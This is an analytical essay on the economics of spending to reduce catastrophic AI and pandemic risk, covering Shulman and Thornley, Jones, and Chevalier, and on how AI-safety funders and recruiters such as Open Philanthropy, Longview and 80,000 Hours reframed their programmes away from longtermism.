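The figure of 0.1 percentage points is a judgement. To make it plausible, Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a vast set of worlds that match everything known about ours and differ in whatever is uncertain. They claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of those worlds. The thought experiment clarifies what the number means but gives a sceptic no new reason to believe it. The package breaks even if it reduces risk by about 0.06 points, a thirtieth of the risk they assume for the decade. A reduction of 0.5 points, their preferred figure, would remove more than a quarter of that risk, which is an ambitious target for ten years.

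The evidence also varies greatly between parts of the package. Pandemic measures make up about 94 per cent of the cost, and Shulman and Thornley have a separate argument for them. One estimate puts the cost of Covid to the United States at $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have come about once a century, which suggests a 1 per cent chance each year. Reducing that chance by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the pandemic measures would cost. This argument doesn't depend on forecasting an unprecedented event, and there is no equivalent argument for AI.

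AI accounts for at most $10 billion, about 3 per cent of the total, so the package could easily pass a cost-benefit test even if the AI work achieved nothing, and the AI work could be excellent value even if the rest was not. On the same conservative values, $10 billion is worth spending on AI if it lowers the decade's risk by about 0.0016 percentage points. If Ord's estimate of 10 per cent for the century is right and the risk is constant, that reduction is about one part in 700 of the decade's risk from AI. If he overstates the risk a hundredfold, the work would have to remove about a seventh of the decade's risk.

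That threshold is low, and this is probably the best version of the government case for AI work. But nobody has shown that $10 billion would meet it, and Shulman and Thornley do not estimate the effect of the AI spending separately. Their use of Ord's figure may also overstate the deaths. His 10 per cent is the chance of existential catastrophe, which includes a permanent loss of human control that most people survive, but they treat it as the chance of an event that kills five billion. They acknowledge that the most dangerous period for AI may be more than a decade away, which would put less of the risk within the ten years they analyse. They think better preparation in later decades partly offsets this.

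### Refuges and the limits of agreement

The two arguments for preventing catastrophe still lead to different conclusions about shelters like the bunker in the forum debate, which matter far more to a longtermist than to anyone else. Shulman and Thornley call these "pure longtermist goods" because they do little for the present generation but improve humanity's long-term prospects. Their main example is refuges, which are large, well-equipped shelters whose occupants could rebuild civilisation after a disaster. Refuges do badly in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

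Shulman and Thornley would have the government fund refuges on the basis of citizens' "altruistic willingness to pay", the amount people would give to uphold their moral commitments. American agencies have sometimes counted this. When the Department of Justice assessed rules on access to public buildings, it considered what people who do not use wheelchairs would pay to help those who do. If Americans would give an average of $5 a year for the sake of the distant future, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year, which they think would build extensive refuges. Longtermists could increase the budget by persuading more people of their view.

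A strong longtermist government would also keep spending after the benefits to living people ran out, and would probably move some money from nuclear war to AI and pandemics. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at 5 per cent, but the chance that nuclear war destroys humanity's potential at only 0.1 per cent. Shulman and Thornley argue that these changes would reduce existential risk only slightly further, because the most effective measures already pass the ordinary cost-benefit test and each measure leaves less risk for the next to reduce. Suppose an engineered pathogen has a 10 per cent chance of spreading and, if it spreads, a 10 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe. The combined risk is 1 per cent. Safer research that halves the first chance, or an observatory that halves the second, would cut the combined risk by half a percentage point. Once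 one is in place, adding the other would cut it by only another quarter of a point.

The claim that cost-benefit analysis and longtermism support similar policies seems least convincing for AI, where delay is one of the most burdensome measures. Shulman and Thornley list very cautious regulation of technology among the burdens a strong longtermist policy would impose, and leave it out of their own package. The two policies differ little if research alone can make AI safe, but they could differ a great deal if safety requires holding AI back for a long time, as MacAskill had warned when he called such agreement fragile.

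Nanda and Alexander recommended a different message, but Shulman and Thornley also want longtermists to limit their demands. They say longtermists should not lobby governments, even in private, for more than cost-benefit analysis and altruistic willingness to pay would justify. One reason is respect for other citizens' preferences. Another is that people may otherwise suspect longtermists of wanting power in order to impose sacrifices on the living, and exclude them from politics altogether.

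### Jones's spending model

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) applies the value of a statistical life to AI alone. During Covid, Jones notes, Americans gave up about 4 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP) to limit a disease that killed roughly 0.3 per cent of those at risk. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual US output per head. Spread over twenty years, that sum could justify spending around 5 per cent of GDP a year, depending on how well the spending works.

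In his model, a typical person with income *y* spends *x* on reducing the risk and consumes the rest. AI either kills everyone at the end of the period, normally ten years, or never does. The person chooses *x* to maximise

*u*(*y* − *x*) + [1 − *δ*(*x*)] × *βV*.

Here *u* is the satisfaction from consumption, *δ*(*x*) is the chance of extinction after spending *x*, *V* is the value of the person's remaining life, and *β* discounts it because it comes later. Future generations do not appear. At the best level of spending, another dollar of safety is worth exactly as much as the dollar of consumption it replaces. If *s* is the share of income spent on safety, this means that

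*s*/(1 − *s*) = responsiveness of the risk × size of the risk × value of life.

The value of life is measured in years of consumption, so $10 million is about 180 years of the average American's consumption, at $56,000 a year. Jones assumes a risk of 1 per cent, and supposes that spending 1 per cent more lowers it by 0.01 per cent of its level. The right-hand side is then 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 per cent.

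In the full model, he assumes that spending can remove at most half of the risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for a decade, which lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. The share falls to 8.3 per cent if the initial risk is 0.5 per cent, or to 5.9 per cent if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk. It rises to 29.5 per cent if the model includes one future generation the size of the present one.

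Jones also ran the model ten million times with randomly chosen inputs, including initial risks between 0 and 2 per cent. With no concern for future people, the best amount to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, and it was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the runs. In a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was too low or too hard to reduce. Jones described his results to Gilson (2026) as "really shockingly large". According to Gilson, 1 per cent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year.

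Jones's spending figures are hard to reconcile with the value of life he uses. He calculates that eliminating all the removable risk would be worth about 60 per cent of one year's GDP. But spending 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for ten years adds up to 158 per cent of a year's GDP, and it eliminates only two-thirds of that risk. The model seems to include ten years of benefit from the spending but only one year of lost consumption. Including all ten years of lost consumption has the same effect in the equations as dividing the risk by ten, and Jones finds that the best amount to spend is zero when the risk is 0.1 per cent. After this correction, it would take a risk of 5 per cent to justify spending 8.3 per cent of GDP. His rough estimate of 1.8 per cent of GDP would become 0.18 per cent, which is still about $56 billion a year.

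The answer depends even more on what safety costs. In Jones's main case, the first 0.1 percentage points of risk reduction cost about a third of a year's GDP, or roughly $10 trillion. Shulman and Thornley expect the same reduction, across three kinds of catastrophe, to cost under $400 billion. A large programme is easy to justify at their price, even after the correction, but may not be worth starting at his. Neither estimate is based on evidence about AI safety work. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a post about Jones's paper, asked how much risk Jones had assumed each dollar would remove.

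### Asteroids and other replies

In *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on the paper, the economist Chevalier (2025) agrees that society should invest significantly in reducing the risk, but questions whether people value preventing extinction at the sum of what they would pay to protect each life. She looks at asteroids, which could also kill people everywhere. By her rough estimate, the United States spent at most $3 billion on planetary defence over ten years and achieved a reduction of about 0.0012 percentage points in the chance of a strike that would wipe out its population. For 340 million people, that implies a value of about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones's approach suggests.

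Chevalier recognises that actual spending does not prove that higher spending would be a mistake. In a 2023 survey, only 9 per cent of Americans thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence. Voters may value the protection highly but be unable to judge whether the government is buying enough of it, and she expects this judgement to be even harder with AI, where the probability of disaster is subjective. She notes that Congress and the President maintained planetary defence in their 2026 budgets while reducing spending on AI risk.

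She also points out that a country gets only part of the benefit of preventing extinction, since other countries are protected too. Other governments may leave the United States to pay, or speed up their own AI development if it slows down. Shulman and Thornley see the shared benefit as a reason for countries to share the cost. A measure that cost $1 trillion and cut the decade's risk by 0.1 percentage points would fail their conservative test for the United States alone, but could be worthwhile for a coalition.

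The economist Gans, in *I think we will be ok*, objects that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligence is to slow AI down dramatically, and that this won't happen because AI is too valuable. If he is right, the main loss from pursuing safety is the benefit of having advanced AI sooner. Jones leaves this loss out by assuming that the technology arrives anyway, while models of when to launch superintelligence include it directly. In an earlier paper, Jones found that if AI also lowers death rates, people could reasonably accept a fairly large risk of extinction to get it.

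## How funders renamed and re-pitched their AI programmes

In 2023 Open Philanthropy, which had funded work on AI risk since 2015, removed the word "longtermism" from the name of the portfolio that paid for this work and called it "Global Catastrophic Risks". Its chief executive, Alexander Berger (2024), explained the new name with the argument from present lives. He wrote in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* that AI and biological risks were not only long-term issues, because both "could threaten the lives of many people in the near future". Several smaller funds also stopped calling their work longtermist, or offered donors both the longtermist and present-lives arguments from the start.

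### Open Philanthropy's names

| Date | Earlier name | New name |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | "Near-termist" work | Global Health and Wellbeing |
| 2023 | Longtermism | Global Catastrophic Risks |
| By March 2024 | Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism) | Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building |
| October 2025 | Potential Risks from Advanced AI | Navigating Transformative AI |
| November 2025 | Open Philanthropy | Coefficient Giving |

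Open Philanthropy already used the phrase "global catastrophic risks". It wrote in an older, undated description of its AI programme that harm from AI "could plausibly reach the level of global catastrophic risks".

Open Philanthropy made the longtermist label part of its structure in 2021, when it promoted Berger to run the organisation jointly with Karnofsky. Berger took charge of global health, scientific research, farm animal welfare and criminal justice reform. Karnofsky kept AI, biosecurity and the recruitment of people who wanted to protect the long-run future. He described Berger's side as seeking verifiable results "within our lifetimes" and his own as aimed at the very long-run future, although an AI catastrophe could also happen within our lifetimes.

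Longtermist staff judged grants roughly by how much they would raise the probability of "a very long-lasting, positive future", while Berger's staff judged them by how much they would improve health or wellbeing, measured for example in years of life. Karnofsky stopped using "near-termism" as a name for Berger's side because it gave the false impression that this work did not value future generations. He kept "longtermism" for his own side, though that word could give the false impression that AI threatened only people not yet born.

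Berger corrected this second impression in a footnote to his annual review. He did not say that anyone at Open Philanthropy had changed their mind about future generations, though elsewhere in the review he said that recent progress had led him personally to expect larger effects from AI.

When Open Philanthropy renamed the recruitment team, it also changed how it described the team's purpose. In 2021 Karnofsky had wanted more people "seeking to safeguard the long-run future". Under the new name, Open Philanthropy wanted more people "who aim to prevent catastrophic events". MacAskill had warned against this kind of change in 2022, objecting to recruiting people who shared longtermists' means but not their goal. However, the team had not given up that goal, since it still spoke of protecting the future of human civilisation.

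Open Philanthropy had separate reasons for also leaving "effective altruism" out of the team's new name. Berger wrote that he wanted "a little more independence" from a community and brand that Open Philanthropy could not control and did not want to. He regretted not opposing a grant to buy Wytham Abbey, an events venue in Oxford. He had not foreseen that an "effective altruist castle" would become a symbol of hypocrisy and damage the reputation of people who had nothing to do with it. It is hard to tell how much Open Philanthropy was avoiding the word "longtermism" and how much it was avoiding the movement associated with it.

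Open Philanthropy renamed its AI programme in October 2025 for a different reason. Its *AI Program Update* (2025) explains that some people had seen how many of the funder's AI grants were about risks and concluded that it opposed AI, or technology in general. Staff wanted a name that also covered work on the benefits of AI, and they preferred to say what they were for. They still expected most of the best grants to be for preventing catastrophes, work they thought markets and governments were neglecting.

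Open Philanthropy gave a fuller explanation on LessWrong, a forum where many users work on or worry about AI risk. It said that its views on losing control of AI had not changed, and that it still found human extinction by that route "scarily plausible". The general announcement warned of catastrophe and danger to civilisation but did not mention extinction. The two versions are consistent, but Open Philanthropy gave its most alarming statement of the danger to readers' lives only to those most likely to be worried already.

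A month later the whole organisation became Coefficient Giving. In *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), it gives three reasons for the change, all unrelated to longtermism. It had worked mainly for Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, and now wanted to advise many donors. People also confused its old name with those of better-known organisations, and "open" no longer fitted because it had stopped publishing notes of nearly every conversation with an expert.

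In an essay for prospective donors, Berger presented AI safety as a problem that markets fail to solve. He argued that companies profit from advancing AI quickly while the risks fall largely on others, so competition leaves safety underfunded (Coefficient Giving, 2025). He added that there was only "a narrow window" for putting safeguards in place. His case for donating does not specify whose lives are at stake, so people who disagree about future generations can accept it.

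### What smaller funds told donors

Founders Pledge, whose members are technology entrepreneurs who promise part of their business proceeds to charity, was using the argument from present lives before Open Philanthropy renamed its portfolio. *Announcing the Founders Pledge Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* (christian.r, 2022), published on the EA Forum on 26 October 2022, recommended the new fund to "both longtermists and non-longtermists". Neither FTX's bankruptcy nor the release of OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT can explain the pitch, since they came about two and five weeks later, respectively.

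Founders Pledge's *Introducing the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund*, written for donors, begins with the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when the Soviet officer Vasily Arkhipov stopped a submarine from launching a nuclear torpedo. It then describes risks that could kill "hundreds of millions or even billions of people alive today". Founders Pledge said that cost-benefit analysis alone could justify some of the work, much as Shulman and Thornley argue for governments. It also said it was committed to longtermism. One of its examples was better protective equipment, which would help against both a natural pandemic like Covid and an engineered pathogen.

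The fund specialised in relations between great powers, and AI was one of several dangers it covered, so gifts to it did not necessarily fund AI work. Founders Pledge also listed grants that the fund's managers had advised other philanthropists to make, including $200,000 for nuclear talks between the United States and China.

Another fund had started with a purely longtermist pitch. Longview Philanthropy, which advises major donors, launched it in August 2022 with Giving What We Can, which helps people give to effective charities. *Announcing the Longtermism Fund* (Townsend, Sim and Kit, 2022) said the fund would aim to reduce existential and catastrophic risks, and to promote and put into practice "key longtermist ideas". It said longtermism was likely to become "significantly more mainstream" with MacAskill's book, and the fund would give longtermism's new supporters something to do. At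 best, it said, the fund might grow as GiveWell had, and GiveWell was then moving hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

Giving What We Can's *Longtermism Fund* (2022) lists the fund's first grants, totalling $175,000. The Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence received $70,000, the biosecurity group SecureBio $60,000, and the Council on Strategic Risks $15,000 for work on nuclear weapons policy. The other $30,000, about a sixth of the total, went to the General Longtermism Team at Rethink Priorities. That grant is the clearest sign that the fund's second purpose influenced its grants.

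In November 2023 the fund became the Emerging Challenges Fund. Giving What We Can told past donors on the 28th, and Townsend (2023) wrote in *Evaluation report* that this was not a "material change to the fund's grantmaking". The main difference was that Longview would now publish its own reports on the grants. Giving What We Can was about to decide whether to recommend the fund and thought it could judge more impartially if it no longer handled the fund's communications. This explains why Giving What We Can stepped back, but not why the fund dropped the word "longtermism" from its name.

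For some time after the change, Giving What We Can still described the fund as supporting work to "safeguard the long-term future of humanity". The organisation's later donor page, *Longview Philanthropy*, refers instead to "global security risks from emerging technologies".

The fund never approached GiveWell's size. Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund* announces that the fund is closing in 2026, after granting more than $3.5 million from over 2,000 donors in four years. Longview decided that running a public fund took too much attention from advising major donors. The first grants suggest that donations were about $40,000 a month in 2022, and the later total suggests an average nearer $75,000 over the four years. This increase is weak evidence that the new name raised donations, because the four-year average includes about fifteen months under the old name and ChatGPT had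 meanwhile put AI in the news every day.

The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, launched in December 2023, grew out of the Long-Term Future Fund. In its pitch to donors, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund (2023) argued that safety research was falling behind AI development, with tens of thousands of researchers making AI more capable and fewer than a thousand working on safety and related policy. It also said that AI companies could not be the only ones safeguarding AI. The pitch does not appeal to future generations. On a donation site, the fund said that transformative AI could arrive "in the next few decades".

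The team behind the AI Risk Mitigation Fund was already choosing AI grants for the older fund. The new fund's *Grants* presents those grants as the team's record and promises "a similar approach" limited to AI. One of those grants paid $200,000 for computing resources for a research group at the University of Cambridge. The two funds made different pitches but could easily have supported the same projects.

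Donors also had less control over the use of their money than the funds' names implied. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund warned that gifts to it would probably free some of the Long-Term Future Fund's money for other uses, because some projects would apply to both. Giving What We Can told donors to the Emerging Challenges Fund that larger funders might give less to the same organisations in response and spend the difference on "other longtermist projects". It added that donors with different values might not welcome this. So a person who gave only to protect people alive today could indirectly pay for work they would not have chosen.

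### Whether the grants changed

According to Berger, Open Philanthropy's grants for global catastrophic risks grew more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022 but hardly grew in 2023, the year the portfolio was renamed. This doesn't support the idea that the new name led to more grants. It is only weak evidence against that idea, because staff numbers had only doubled while grants grew sevenfold, and Open Philanthropy spent 2023 hiring people who could make more grants later.

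At the end of 2022 it had begun to reconsider how to divide its money between global health and catastrophic risks. It decided to roughly double spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years if it could find good enough projects. Berger gave three reasons.

The first was the loss of the FTX Future Fund. Open Philanthropy had expected the fund to give tens of billions of dollars eventually, so the collapse cut Open Philanthropy's forecast of total giving from all donors by more than half. Where it lacks better data, Open Philanthropy assumes that the good achieved in a field rises with the logarithm of total spending. The value of an extra dollar is then inversely proportional to total spending, so halving the spending doubles that value.

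Open Philanthropy's own assets had also fallen by about half during 2022, largely because shares in Meta, Facebook's parent company, lost value. They later recovered half of the loss. With less money, Open Philanthropy raised the minimum standard for its health grants. It thought that most of them were only slightly better than the minimum, so a small rise would exclude many. Its grants for catastrophic risks varied much more, and the best were far above the standard, so a shortage of money weakened the case for health grants more.

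The third reason was AI's progress and the attention ChatGPT attracted. AI risk was no longer a neglected topic of conversation, but Berger still saw few other philanthropists funding work on it. New laws, summits and government AI safety institutes also suggested such work could achieve more than before.

All three reasons would have applied if the portfolio had still been called "Longtermism". Open Philanthropy also tightened its standard for catastrophic-risk grants after FTX collapsed, to avoid the careless spending of the previous year. It cut its support for GiveWell's recommended charities to $100 million a year. EA Funds, which runs several charitable funds, reports that Coefficient Giving has since raised the figure for 2026 from $175 million to $1 billion, a one-off increase made because it expects more money from donors.

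There is little sign that the new names changed what the AI grants were for. In 2023 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for testing AI agents built on language models and for forecasting the effects of such models, because so many new models had appeared. When it renamed the programme in 2025, it said that it was not leaving any area or changing how it chose grants. Coefficient Giving's *Navigating Transformative AI* still lists the same three kinds of work, which are technical research, governance and training people for the field. It also lists projects that would be especially useful if transformative AI comes soon, which reflects a view about when it might arrive.

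There is also little evidence that new names brought in new donors for AI. Moskovitz and Tuna had been paying for this work for years, so a new name would probably have made little difference to them. Over 20 other philanthropists told Open Philanthropy that they were interested in grants to reduce AI risk, but each gave far less to the cause than Open Philanthropy did. Donors other than Good Ventures gave over $100 million through the organisation in 2024 and more than twice that in 2025, but most of this money went to global health, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy.

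Open Philanthropy also did not use the argument from present lives as a test for AI grants. By 2024 it wanted its health grants to buy a year of healthy life for about $50. On the rough inputs that Lifland used in 2022, AI work saves a year of life for between $9 and $38, which would meet that bar. If reducing the risk costs ten times as much, the range rises to roughly $90 to $380, which would not. Berger's review does not make this comparison. In 2025 he wrote that formal calculations are less useful for individual grants when the goal is hard to measure, such as lowering the probability of catastrophe, and that the organisation relies more on qualitative comparisons there.

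### Barnes's objection

Some longtermists disliked the new names. Tom Barnes, in *Mildly against the Longtermism --> GCR shift*, welcomed the extra people and money that the change would probably bring to preventing catastrophes, but he thought other longtermist work would suffer. He guessed that concern about public relations explained nearly all the change.

He argued that, for a longtermist who adds up everyone's well-being, preventing a catastrophe may be the smaller part of the task. If humanity would achieve only 1 per cent of its potential by surviving, preventing extinction gains that 1 per cent, while turning an acceptable future into a great one gains the other 99. A funder looking only for catastrophes to prevent would then miss the larger gain. But the ratio depends on the starting assumption. If survival alone would bring half of the potential value, the two gains are equal.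 The comparison also leaves out how much a given sum of money could do towards either.

Barnes was right that work of this kind gets little money. The Long-Term Future Fund closed in 2026, and its successor at EA Funds, the Transformative AI Fund, will consider projects on "flourishing futures" and on whether digital minds can have experiences. EA Funds expects these projects to receive a small minority of the new fund's grants, and the fund will support work on biological and nuclear risks only where they involve AI. Coefficient Giving renamed its AI programme in 2025 to make room for similar work on "better futures", but the vast majority of its AI grants would still go to reducing risk.

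It is much less clear that the new labels caused the shortage. The Long-Term Future Fund kept its name while making more than 820 grants worth almost $35 million, yet it came to concentrate mostly on AI risk despite its "broadly longtermist" remit, according to *Closing the LTFF* (2026). Its managers gave up the name because its reputation rested on their own judgement, which a new team would not share. One person who replied to Barnes made a similar point about the wider movement. He said longtermists had long concentrated on extinction and neglected other ways of improving the future, so attention to lesser catastrophes might correct a mistake.

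Barnes also doubted that the new label was honest. He thought it "somewhat deceptive" for funders to offer the public another reason for AI work without disclosing their own, if they support it for the sake of future generations. He thought people recruited that way might also fail to change course if the longtermist case turned out to be wrong, because nobody had taught them to compare causes impartially. He found it disorienting that the movement had promoted MacAskill's book heavily and then, soon afterwards, almost disowned the word "longtermism" with little explanation.

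Several people who replied rejected the charge of deception. A technical AI safety researcher wrote that he was not a longtermist and that the broader name described a coalition that included people like him. A researcher at Giving What We Can said the organisation had renamed its own cause area from "creating a better future" to "reducing global catastrophic risks" to include donors with different motives, though it would still recommend projects that made sense only to longtermists. These are good answers where the funder's own staff hold both views, but Barnes's objection remains strong against a longtermist who privately doubts that present lives justify the work.

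Barnes suspected that someone who cared only about the present generation should give to animal welfare or global health, though he said he had not done the calculation. A member of the Effective Institutions Project, which advises on funding, replied that its rough estimates favoured preventing catastrophes even over a ten-year period. Those estimates left out animal welfare, and donors relying on them would have to accept very uncertain figures.

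Another critic thought the earlier language was more dishonest than the new names. Nanda and Alexander had told people that AI might kill everyone they knew. But in this critic's view, many longtermists took seriously only disasters that left fewer than about one person in ten thousand alive, or about 800,000 people today. A funder who sincerely uses the phrase "global catastrophic risk" should also care about disasters that kill half of humanity.

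A commenter who had tested messages for EA organisations questioned the assumption underlying the dispute, that the new language was better for public relations. He knew of no research showing this, and his tests often gave surprising results. Barnes had cited Zabel's case for recruiting people directly to work on existential risk. Zabel denied that public relations was her main reason. She had drafted her argument in the summer of 2022, before FTX collapsed, and said she had since become more inclined to speak of global catastrophic risks because she expected advanced AI sooner.

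## Recruiting people to AI safety without longtermism

Before Open Philanthropy renamed its recruitment team, the grantmaker who led it had proposed a larger change. In *EA and Longtermism*, Zabel (2023) argued that people who fear an AI catastrophe should talk to newcomers more about the catastrophe and less about EA and longtermism. She wrote it as a retreat memo in July 2022 and published it in June 2023. The view was her own, not Open Philanthropy's policy, but her job gave it weight. One commenter said he was voicing his doubts partly because people have an incentive not to disagree with EA funders.

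### Zabel's argument

The full title says that EA and longtermism are "not a crux for saving the world". A crux is a belief that settles what someone will do. Zabel did not object to either set of ideas, but she thought people no longer had to accept them to see why preventing an AI catastrophe mattered.

Many of the people Zabel worked with had started with EA's use of evidence and arithmetic to help others as much as possible, moved on to longtermism, and then concluded that AI was the most pressing problem. She thought this route had produced a dedicated group but had also lost some good people, who might find the ideas too utilitarian or too abstract, or prefer to work on something closer to them in time and place. She expected such people to nod along and then do something that excited them more, rather than reject EA outright. The word "longtermism" also made them think of sustainability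 and distant problems, which was misleading if the danger was close.

The old route made more sense when dangerous AI seemed far off or unlikely. Few people would work on it then unless they already cared a great deal about future generations, so philosophical agreement filtered for people willing to do the work. By 2022 Zabel thought this filter was no longer necessary, because AI had visibly improved and more credible people were warning about it. Covid had also made engineered pandemics easier to imagine and shown that respected institutions could cope badly. When she published the memo, she added that AI's progress now seemed a stronger reason than all the others.

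She asked readers to imagine waking up with no memory of how they had come to the problem, knowing only that the risks might be imminent. She argued that they would try to convince people that the risks were large and near, and would be unlikely to invent EA and longtermism as the best way to interest others.

Zabel's alternative pitch therefore started with the warning that "you and your loved ones might literally die" because a few people were being reckless with technology. She pointed out that many of the most popular stories are about saving the world. Nanda had already proposed a similar short pitch, but he was mainly revising introductions to EA. Zabel also wanted courses, events and groups for people whose motives had nothing to do with EA. She noted that people with no interest in the movement already do much of the good in global health and farm animal welfare.

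She had other complaints about the old route. She found it "a bit dicey" to introduce people to EA as a general way of doing good while expecting them to end up working on existential risk. One movement also had to accommodate both people who wanted to discuss insect sentience freely and people in government policy who needed to look respectable. And she suspected that EAs overrated the route they had taken themselves, because it attracted people whose company they enjoyed and rewarded skill at philosophy.

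Zabel wanted only a medium-sized shift of effort, for a few years, and thought the EA route should stay strong. She said the best evidence against her view was that she knew relatively few people working full time on AI or biological risk who had been drawn in by existential risk alone, though this was less true in 2023 than in 2022. Most recruits would be expected to come through EA because most recruiting had gone through it, but she still found their share surprisingly large.

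### Separate student groups

Students interested in AI safety often used to meet inside an EA group. Columbia University Effective Altruism, for example, ran an AI safety reading group. At Georgia Tech, the AI Safety Initiative, a student group that aims to steer AI research and policy "for society's benefit", runs reading groups, talks by researchers and independent projects. *AI safety university groups*, an early case for such groups, reported that they could attract dozens of participants, many of whom a general EA group would not have reached.

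In *AI safety field building vs EA CB* ("CB" stands for "community building"), an organiser who had helped run the AI safety group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) compared a year of its programmes with the EA programmes there. The AI safety programmes received about five times as many applications after similar amounts of publicity. Their participants included about two dozen students who had done well in international competitions or had significant research experience, while very few such students took part in the EA programmes. The organiser thought the pattern was similar at Harvard, Stanford and Cambridge, with somewhat smaller ratios.

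This supports Zabel's view that EA was missing capable people. But a course on AI would appeal to many MIT students who did not fear catastrophe, especially after ChatGPT made the subject famous. The organiser called the evidence anecdotal and thought early enthusiasm might not turn into careers.

The organiser also saw a practical advantage in dropping the charitable label. Salaries for student organisers, rented offices and workshops in large venues look less odd for a group about AI than for one that is supposed to be about altruism.

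*Where on the continuum of pure EA to pure AIS should you be?* cautions that the successful AI safety groups were only about a year old. They were at top universities, with plenty of money and unusually committed organisers, whose successors might not share their values. It adds that local groups for 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can almost all disappeared as EA groups took their place. AI safety groups could replace EA groups in the same way, although Zabel had wanted both kinds of group.

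### Courses that begin with AI

Dropping the EA label did not always change a course's content. In early 2022, the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative ran an eight-week course that it did not brand as EA, hoping to reach a different audience. *Introducing the Existential Risks Introductory Course (ERIC)* (nandini and McDougall, 2022) describes a syllabus that opened with about a hundred minutes of reading from *The Precipice*, covered AI in week four, and covered longtermism, with some criticism of it, in week seven. A commenter said the material was almost entirely EA and longtermist, and asked whether the course was a neutral introduction or a way of recruiting. The organisers replied that they had not really tried to make it independent of EA. They had wanted to focus on one subject that many EAs cared about, without first building "the whole tower of assumptions".

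The best-known technical course opened with AI from early on. An older *Technical AI Safety Reading List*, adapted from the syllabus of Cambridge's EA group, starts with what AGI is and how people might build it. By early 2023, according to Reynolds's *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*, the second week covered the problem of giving an AI system the wrong goal. Later weeks covered ways to supervise systems too capable for people to check unaided, and interpretability, the study of how models work internally. A more recent participant's account, *Completing the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Course*, lists the course's topics as the nature of the technical problem, safer training, interpretability, limiting harm and how to start contributing.

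So the syllabus has become more practical, but it had no opening argument about future generations to drop. The organisation behind it changed more. Cambridge EA's *Contribute by facilitating the AGI Safety Fundamentals Programme* advertised for discussion leaders for the course that ran from January to March 2022. BlueDot Impact's *Applications open for AGI Safety Fundamentals* explains that the same team left later that year to found a separate charity. The advertisement for BlueDot Impact's *5-day Intro to Transformative AI course* gives the speed of change in AI as the first reason to join.

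### 80,000 Hours turns to AGI

On 20 March 2025 the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours announced that it would put its new effort into helping people make the arrival of AGI go well. Bowerman (2025), in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, justified the change by arguing that AGI by 2030 was plausible, much sooner than most of the staff would have predicted five years earlier. Bowerman added that few people were working on the risks, that people could still influence laws and norms because these were not yet fixed, and that 80,000 Hours was in a good position to help more people do that.

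It had ranked AI as its top problem since 2016, so the main change was in how much other work it did. It kept its existing articles online but planned little or no research on careers unrelated to AI, and less work to build the EA community. It admitted that it was "taking a bet" and that other causes would become more neglected.

These reasons depend on how soon AGI might arrive, and 80,000 Hours did not use them to replace longtermism. Its stated aim was still to do the most good for others "over the long term". The announcement on the EA Forum and the later version on the organisation's website, 80,000 Hours' *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), differ in a few telling places:

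| | EA Forum, March 2025 | Website, as revised in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When AGI could plausibly arrive | "by 2030" | "within the next decade" |
| Question about values | "Are EA values still important?" | "Does this represent a change in values?" |
| Whose values they are | "EA values" | "our core values", informed by EA |
| Ideas that remain useful | "EA-style thinking" about moral status, neglectedness and leverage | "niche ideas" about moral status, neglectedness and future generations |

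The website version mentions EA less but adds an explicit reference to future generations. Different audiences may explain the difference in tone, since most Forum readers already know EA and many visitors to a careers website do not.

Some of the sharpest critics shared the concern about AI. One commenter, who worked on AI full time and mostly accepted strong longtermism, thought a central EA organisation should not commit itself to one cause. The commenter cited a survey in which about 30 per cent of EAs said they would not have joined if the movement had not focused on their top cause. 80,000 Hours attracts people who want to do good in general, so it could lose some of them by committing to one cause.

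The discussion then returned to the question Lifland had tried to settle with his cost-per-life estimates. The same commenter thought that putting existential risk above animal welfare and global health probably does require longtermism. Somebody replied that spending a few billion dollars a year on campaigning for a pause might buy a year of healthy life for about a dollar. That figure assumes the campaign would be certain to succeed and would give everyone alive an extra year.

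A staff member at 80,000 Hours who supported the change conceded that it might harm EA's intellectual life, and compared this harm to "eating the seed corn". Another, Binksmith, hoped that an explicit focus on AGI would make the organisation more open about which problems it considered most pressing. The explicit focus partly addresses Zabel's worry about honesty, because visitors can now see where the advice is likely to lead them.

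### Who came, and why

Zabel was concerned about people who would work on existential risk but were put off or unmoved by EA and longtermism. There are no good figures for how many such people exist. The closest evidence is a survey of New York University students by Caviola, Morrisey and Lewis (2022), *Most students who would agree with EA ideas haven't heard of EA*. Of the 938 students whose answers were analysed, only 7.4 per cent could explain what EA was. After reading a one-page introduction to EA, 8.8 per cent agreed with it, wanted to learn more and scored highly on two scales measuring altruism and concern for effectiveness. Only 12 of these roughly 83 students had already heard of EA. In a university of about 50,000 students, that implies about 3,800 who would be very sympathetic to EA but had not heard of it.

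Those 3,800 liked the introduction to EA when they saw it, so they are not the recruits Zabel thought EA was losing. Their reaction supports advertising EA more widely at least as much as it supports leaving it out. But they might not have done much about it. In the whole sample, 27 per cent said they would sign up for an EA newsletter, but only 8.7 per cent of those clicked on the link, and at most two people signed up.

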